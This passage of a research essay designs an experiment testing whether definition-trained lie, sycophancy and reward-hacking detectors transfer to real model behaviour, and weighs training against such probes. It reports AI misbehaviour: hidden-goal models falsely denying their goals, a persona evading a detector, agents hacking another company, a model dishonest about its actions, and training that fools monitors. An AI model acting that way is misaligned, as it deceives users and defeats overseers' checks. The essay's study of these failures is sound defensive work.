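### Choices to make in advance

Many small choices can affect the result, and a team that makes them after seeing the scores can find support for almost any conclusion. Noël tried 12 versions of an earlier study's procedure, all consistent with its published description. They differed in details such as which layers counted and whether the averages included blank tokens. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other factor. At one stage, changing how a file marked line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

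Noël also describes changing a pass mark during the analysis. Agreement between two halves of the data was 0.700, below the original mark of 0.75. Switching to a different measure with a mark of 0.90 turned the fail into a pass on the same data. Noël later returned to a measure with its original mark. The episode shows how reasonable changing a pass mark can seem at the time.

The team should publish its choices before it collects the test data:

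1. Choose the layer with the help of a fifth concept that plays no part in the results, and use that layer for every detector. Report the other layers separately.
2. Average the activations over the reply's tokens, since Luikham's detectors did poorly at the end of the prompt.
3. Set the threshold so that each detector flags 1% of a separate collection of honest chat replies. This requires no recorded lies, so it doesn't give the definition-trained detectors any behaviour to learn from.
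4. Fix the instructions for labelling behaviour, including the judge model and its cut-off.
5. State which results would count as success or failure.

Step 3 needs a separate collection because choosing a threshold on the test data fixes the false-alarm rate on that data in advance. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds for agent tasks this way, so their 1% false-alarm rate does not predict the rate on new tasks. The choice of judge also affects the results. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same model outputs with different judges and cut-off rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

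### Three versions of one model

The experiment needs an open-weight model whose developer has released both the base and chat-tuned versions. The team makes a third version by training the chat-tuned model further on ordinary data unrelated to the four concepts, similar to a routine update. The chat-tuned version generates the main test conversations, and all three versions process them. The further-trained version also generates its own responses to the original prompts, because its behaviour may have changed.

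For each version, the team should test both the old detectors and new ones trained on the same texts. Jayabahu shows why testing only one kind isn't enough. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B played the ally-and-rival game under 14 different system prompts. A single detector, trained once and kept fixed, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals. Detectors trained afresh for each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own might suggest that some prompts had reversed how the model represents truth. Under one prompt, both detectors were perfectly accurate with allies, but with rivals the new one scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

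A fixed detector sometimes does worse than a retrained one. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a detector from the original game fell to 0.282, while one trained on the new task reached 1.000.

### Controls

A detector trained on definitions could recognise the behaviour well for reasons unrelated to the concept. Each control below tests for one such reason.

| Control | What the team does | Explanation it can exclude |
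|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | Trains on word counts from the same examples and applies the result to the same tests | Shared vocabulary |
| Shuffled labels | Retrains the detector many times with the labels assigned at random | Luck in the fitting procedure |
| Random directions | Scores directions that involved no training | A test that almost any direction would pass |
| Another concept | Applies a detector trained on definitions of, say, ambition | A response to some general feature of the test |
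| The model's own answer | Asks the model whether it lied, and measures how strongly it leans towards yes or no | An advantage that a simple question would also give |

A second text-only classifier, trained on the test conversations, can show how well their wording alone separates the classes. In Noël's 400 prompts, word counts alone separated tests from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. This classifier was trained on labelled examples of the same kind, so comparing it with a detector trained on other data isn't fair. But a detector's success on prompts that word counts separate this well is weak evidence about activations.

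Detectors with shuffled labels can score high if the researcher takes the best result across layers. When Noël applied this control to four models from an earlier study, the shuffled detectors reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Whether a model beat the control depended on the prompt format, and no model beat it convincingly in both formats. In the proposed experiment, the shuffled detectors must use the same fixed layer as the real ones.

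A random direction does better than one might expect if the two groups differ a lot overall. Let δ be the difference between their average activations, and let tr(Σ) be the total variance within the groups, added up over all the numbers in an activation. For a random direction, the squared separation *d*² averages roughly

|δ|² / tr(Σ)

In Noël's data, this predicted an AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer after flipping reversed scores, and the observed average was 0.599. The best of a thousand random directions will do much better than the average one, as Anthropic's sleeper agent experiments showed. A sensible test would require the detector to beat at least 95% of the random directions and 95% of the shuffled detectors.

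The model's own answer is a strong baseline. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared it with their transformer detector on eight models that they or others had fine-tuned to have hidden goals. The median AUROC was 0.913 for the model's preference between the two answers and 0.908 for the detector. The detector may still be useful where training has taught the model to give false answers confidently, but the experiment should measure that advantage directly.

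### What the flags would be worth in use

AUROC treats lies and honest replies as equally common, but a working monitor sees far more honest replies. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges and the model lies in 100 of them. A detector that catches 95% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate flags 95 of the lies and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest exchanges. Only about 0.9% of its flags are right. In general,

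share of flags that are right = *p r* / (*p r* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

where *p* is the share of exchanges that contain a lie, *r* is the share of lies caught and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

This is an excellent detector by the usual standard. If its scores were normally distributed, its AUROC would be about 0.998. But only about one flagged exchange in 106 would contain a lie, so nobody could safely act on a flag without checking it. The detector could still be useful for choosing what to review, because only one in 10,000 exchanges chosen at random would contain a lie.

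For half of the detector's flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 honest replies. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is that low would take about 32,000 honest replies, even if the detector flagged none of them. The experiment should therefore include far more honest conversations than lies, and the honest conversations should come from ordinary use.

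Methods with similar AUROCs can also perform very differently at a strict threshold. On agent tasks with the largest Qwen model, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best detector had only a slightly higher AUROC than a strong text monitor, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful steps it caught was 25 to 28 percentage points higher.

### Full, partial and failed transfer

The answer depends on how well the detectors recognise uninstructed behaviour in the chat-tuned model, in situations left out of every detector's training data. The benchmark is the detector trained on that behaviour, because a detector trained on definitions can't reasonably be expected to do better. The cut-offs in this table are judgement calls, but the team has to set them before it sees any scores.

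| Verdict | Result for the detector trained on definitions |
|---|---|
| Full transfer | AUROC within 0.05 of the behaviour-trained detector's, both with and without a mention of the concept. At the preset threshold, it catches at least 80% as many cases and flags no more than 2% of honest replies in either group |
| Partial transfer | It beats all the controls, and behaviour raises its flag rate more than a mention does, but it misses at least one standard for full transfer |
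| Failed transfer | It doesn't beat all the controls, or a mention raises its flag rate at least as much as the behaviour does |
| No verdict | The behaviour-trained detector has an AUROC below 0.80, so the test has no adequate standard of comparison |

The hypothetical detector with effects of 82 and 9 points would fail, despite its AUROC of about 0.79 in conversations that don't mention lying. It has picked up something related to lying, but in use it would mostly flag people discussing the subject.

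A claim about definitions in general would require full transfer for lying, sycophancy and reward hacking, each with at least eight of its ten wordings. If only the best wording succeeds, someone building a detector without recorded behaviour wouldn't know which to use. The detector trained on a mixture of all ten might solve this problem, and its result should be judged separately.

Detectors may transfer only partly, and the remedy depends on how they fall short. A detector that scores lies above honest answers but raises too many false alarms may only need a new threshold. If it works only on instructed lies, more definitions are unlikely to help, and the builder needs examples closer to unprompted behaviour. Success on reward hacking but not on lying would support using definitions only for reward hacking. None of these results would show that the detected concept helps produce the behaviour.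 Showing that requires the steering and removal tests described earlier.

### Rare spontaneous behaviour

Even full transfer would leave some doubt about the lies that matter most. The experiment has to use situations that produce lies fairly often to collect enough of them. A lie that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary exchanges may have different causes from one that occurs in every third attempt under pressure. Jayabahu had a similar difficulty even in a simple game. When the model had to infer the secret bit, no attempt produced a model that lied reliably, so the clearest results apply only to a bit stated in the prompt.

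If one exchange in 10,000 contained a lie, a follow-up on ordinary traffic would need about 600,000 labelled exchanges to find 60 lies. Even if the detector caught all 60, it could still be missing up to 5% of such lies. The team couldn't use the detector to find the cases, because the search would leave out the lies that the detector misses. The team would need a random sample or an independent method, such as comparing agents' reports with their logs.

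Some behaviour may appear only in circumstances that the team doesn't think to test. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, a detector caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When it identified the user as a free-tier customer, the model gave the same kind of denial, but the detector caught only 2%. The researchers suggest that the model plays a different character for free users, one that in some sense doesn't believe it has the hidden goal. If so, the detector was right not to flag a lie, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would still have missed the hidden goal.

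## Deciding whether to go ahead with behavioural training

Nobody has yet run this experiment, but developers have to decide now how to make their chat models more honest. Behavioural training can mean three things. Developers can train the detector on recorded lies, which leaves the language model unchanged. They can train the language model on examples of honest conduct or reward it for such conduct, and use the detector only to check the result. Or they can use the detector's score as the training signal, so that the language model's weights change in whatever way lowers the score.

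The table gives recommendations for using a detector trained on definitions, based on the verdicts from the proposed experiment. We don't yet know whether such a detector transfers to behaviour, so the last row applies for now.

| Transfer | Train the detector on behaviour | Train the language model, with the detector as an outside check | Use the detector's score as the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
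| Full | Not needed, but collect enough behaviour to retest the detector | Go ahead, and count the score as one piece of evidence | Small trials first, judged by tests that play no part in the training |
| Partial | Collect the kinds of behaviour the detector misses | Go ahead if other tests cover those kinds | Research only |
| Failed | Necessary for a usable detector | Go ahead only if other evidence is good enough, and ignore the score | Do not |
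| Unknown | Collect a test set first, then decide | As for failed transfer, but take baseline measurements first | Research only |

### Recording behaviour for the detector

If detectors trained on definitions transferred fully to behaviour, the developer could skip recording the 1,000 verified training cases per behaviour in the proposed experiment. It would still need the test cases, about 200 of them, and new ones after each model update.

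Full transfer would also avoid some danger, because detectors could be trained on definitions and stories alone, without setting up situations in which a capable agent misbehaves and can do real harm. In the 2026 case mentioned earlier, agents facing an effectively impossible benchmark hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

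If definitions fail, the developer needs recorded behaviour that resembles the behaviour the detector is meant to catch. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports on linear probes trained on instructed lies, using activations from Qwen3-14B. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 on new instructed lies and 1.00 on a game in which the prompt also tells the model to lie. On MASK, where the model lies under pressure, they reached only 0.73, even at the best layer.

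When it is unknown whether a detector trained on definitions will transfer to behaviour, the developer should prepare the test cases first, since they will be needed whatever the result. Provided the recording is safe, a mistake at this stage wastes little more than effort, because the developer can discard a bad detector and the language model is unchanged.

### When the detector only checks the result

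A detector that responds to mentions of lying can report success when the model has merely stopped talking about it. Suppose a developer trains an agent to report honestly on its own work and tests it on 1,000 reports before and after. The agent writes out some reasoning before each report, and in half the cases the reasoning mentions honesty or lying. Suppose also that the detector has the invented flag rates from the previous section: 92% and 12% for lies with and without a mention, and 85% and 1% for honest reports. If mentions are equally common in lies and honest reports, two possible outcomes of the training look like this:

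| | Before training | Training removes most of the talk but no lies | Training removes most of the lies but no talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Reports with a mention | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Reports flagged | 448 | 74 | 432 |
| Share flagged among reports without a mention | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Flags fall by 84% for the trained model that lies as often as before, but by only 4% for the one that has almost stopped lying. A developer who chose between the two models by counting flags would keep the one that lies more.

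The developer could catch the mistake by comparing only reports without a mention, as in the last row, or by inserting the same mention into every conversation. Both comparisons need a lot of data, because 3.2% of 500 reports is only 16 flags. Checking each report against the log would be better still, because it counts the lies directly. But that works only for lies that somebody can check, and developers want detectors mainly for the rest.

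The example is invented, but both errors in it have real counterparts. In earlier tests, detectors performed close to chance on models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave without mentioning it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports the opposite error. A fine-tuned Llama model answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe for a dessert of that name, and a newly trained harmfulness detector gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

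Even a detector that transferred fully before the training needs to be tested again afterwards. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) is mildly reassuring. After harmful fine-tuning, an unchanged detector still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and resetting its threshold partly restored its decisions. If the detector fails the second test, the developer has to judge the training by other evidence.

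### Training on the detector's score

Training a language model against a detector can make the detector uninformative. Researchers have studied how serious this is for toxicity, harmful requests and lying, in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All the detectors in the studies below were trained on labelled replies rather than definitions.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They had it reply to toxic online comments, labelled the replies with a separate text classifier, and trained each linear probe on 500 of them. The model then wrote five candidate replies to each of 10,000 comments. They used a probe to select the least and most toxic of each five, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic, using direct preference optimisation. For comparison, they also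 selected replies with the text classifier, and with the average score of ten probes.

Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The last two columns give the AUROC of detectors not used in the training, some fitted before it and some after.

| What chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | Detectors fitted before | Detectors fitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
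| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The detectors did worst when a text classifier guided the training, though one would expect them to suffer most when probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences favours keeping the features that the probe uses. A simpler explanation may be noise, since they ran each version once, measured toxicity on only 100 prompts and call their results noisy. Another may be that the text classifier's version left the fewest toxic replies for a new detector to learn from. They also could not tell whether training with probes had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic wording.

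Their other method gave weaker results. They trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalising it for activations that looked toxic:

loss = (error in predicting the comments) + λ × (the probe's probability of toxicity)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Toxic replies rose to 38% without the penalty and 35% with it, a difference of three replies in 100. New detectors did about equally well in both cases, with AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.973.

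In that method, the probe stayed fixed while the model changed. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests whether updating the probe helps. The researchers started with chat models that complied with harmful requests because their refusal mechanism had been removed or had never existed. They compared three options: freezing the probe, retraining it from its current weights as the model changed, and restarting it from scratch at every step. The training objective also limited how far the model's output probabilities could move from the original model's.

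With a frozen probe, the replies remained largely harmful. Both ways of updating the probe substantially reduced harmful replies but modestly weakened the model's other abilities. A newly trained linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer. The models rarely refused outright, and instead reinterpreted the request as something harmless or changed the subject with an enthusiastic opening.

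*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses the same basic design and gives detailed figures. Its researchers fitted the first probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from an existing dataset. In each of up to 50 steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored every token of the answers. The training then lowered

loss = average of max(0, 1 + *z*) + *β* × (change in output probabilities)

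where *z* is a token's score, positive for harmful, and *β* sets how strongly the second term holds the model in place. The first term is zero once every token scores −1 or below.

The researchers chose the version of each model that gave the least harmful answers to one set of prompts while keeping at least 95% of its general ability. They then tested it on 40 other harmful prompts. The harm score runs from 0 to 1, and another language model assigns it. These are the results for a single linear probe:

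| Probe during training | Harm score, Mistral 7B | Harm score, Llama 3 8B | AUROC of a new probe, Mistral 7B | AUROC of a new probe, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continually updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Restarted at every step | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Direct preference optimisation on 750 pairs of replies from the same source lowered the harm score to 0.15 for Mistral and 0.52 for Llama, so the updated probes did better with a similar amount of data. The difference between updating and restarting is less certain, because the continually updated Llama model scored 0.22 in one of the paper's evaluations and 0.35 in another on the same 40 prompts.

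A low harm score also doesn't mean that the answers were good, because a detector's score only identifies what the training should avoid. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers from the continually updated models the researchers selected, and many answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text.

The improvement was also fragile. Further training on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised the harm score of one probe-trained Llama model from 0.09 to 0.83. The same training raised the score of the original Llama, which had conventional safety training, from 0.11 to 0.12. A developer that relied on this method could lose the benefit in a routine update.

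The honesty results are closer to the question here. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against continually updated detectors of instructed lies. On 100 MASK prompts, the share of answers that agreed with the model's stated beliefs rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of 16. The answers remained coherent. In one case, the trained model challenged the premise that the T. rex never existed, whereas the original model had written an article "proving" it.

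These gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used MASK scores to pick the most honest of up to 30 saved versions, then reported those same scores. But the gains show that a detector can be useful for training without transferring fully. The detectors of instructed lies separated MASK's lies from its honest answers with an AUROC of only 0.73, yet training against such detectors seems to have made the model more honest on MASK.

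A developer could update a definition-trained detector in the same way, by running the definitions through the changed model and refitting the detector. The detector would then match the new activations, but it would still be trained on the same definitions. If the original responds to talk about lying, the refitted one will too, and the training will reward the model for avoiding the subject. Failed transfer is therefore a reason not to use the score at all. If transfer is partial or unknown, research on small models is reasonable, but the developer needs a separate measure of lying to find out whether the training worked.

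### The case for waiting

Training may change the representations that the developer meant to measure. If nobody tested the detector before training, a poor result afterwards could mean either that the detector never recognised lies or that it did until training spoiled it. Wehner and Fritz's result with the text classifier suggests that training could spoil a detector even when it doesn't use that detector.

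The developer can save a copy of the model before training and test the detector on it later, but this only shows whether the detector worked on the old model. People will use the new model, and successful training makes it harder to test the detector there, because the remaining lies are rarer and may be of a different kind.

A broader objection to using the score as the training signal is that developers may lose the means of finding out what a model is doing. For this reason, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* responds to this objection by reporting that new detectors still worked after such training. It also supports Neel Nanda's view that it is reasonable to research the use of model internals in training.

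The answer is only partly convincing. The main tests of harmfulness detectors used replies from an existing dataset, so they don't show that a detector would catch the trained model's remaining misconduct. The models were also small, and the researchers leave open what stronger training would do. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the method out of products for now. It is a much weaker argument against training on behaviour when the detector is kept out of the training.

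### The case for proceeding

Developers can find out in other ways whether training has gone wrong, as OpenAI recently did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. OpenAI withheld it but hopes to train further models from the same base model. OpenAI found the problem through behavioural tests and still had the earlier base model to return to.

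Tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model built for long tasks that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company found them during limited internal use. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This example supports going ahead in small steps more than relying on tests. It is less reassuring about lying than about other failures, because people can use a model for a long time without noticing a good lie.

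Monitoring is another check. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI applies classifiers to the activations at every token a model generates, and passes possible problems to automated investigators that examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computation used by the activity it monitors. The activation classifiers could share a concept detector's weaknesses, but checking a model's actions doesn't depend on those classifiers.

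Delaying training until a better detector is available also means that a chat model that lies to its users will go on lying in the meantime. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to research, though OpenAI told the outlet nothing about the cost of testing detectors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company also says pausing the training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

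These are a company's statements about its own sacrifices, and what harms one developer may not harm the public. They also concern long pauses, whereas testing a detector on a few hundred lies and a larger number of honest replies is a small job. The stronger case is for a short delay, long enough to measure how often the model lies and how the detector scores those lies. Waiting to settle the transfer question would postpone training that could reduce lying, and the developer can judge that training without the detector.

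### What one developer wants established first

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training, and calls it an "aspirational north star" because it is harder to make rigorous arguments about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants.

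The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' main recommendations. Developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and decide what level of this recognition would block a run. They should isolate the training environment and attack it themselves to find gaps. Live monitoring should catch most misaligned actions, and serious alerts should be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

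According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Restoring a saved checkpoint does not undo those uses.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow the company's releases. InfoCom reports that in December OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, since OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

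These are general conditions for training frontier models, not guidance on concept detectors. But they put the burden of proof on the developer that wants to continue, and the same principle can be applied to a training run that uses a definition-trained detector as a check. Before such a run, the developer could:

1. Save the model and the detector, along with the texts used to train the detector.
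2. Count the model's lies in a fixed set of situations where somebody can check them.
3. Measure the detector's flag rates on lies and honest replies, with and without a mention of lying.
4. Set aside some behavioural tests that will play no part in the training.
5. Decide which results would stop the run, such as a large fall in flags without a similar fall in counted lies.
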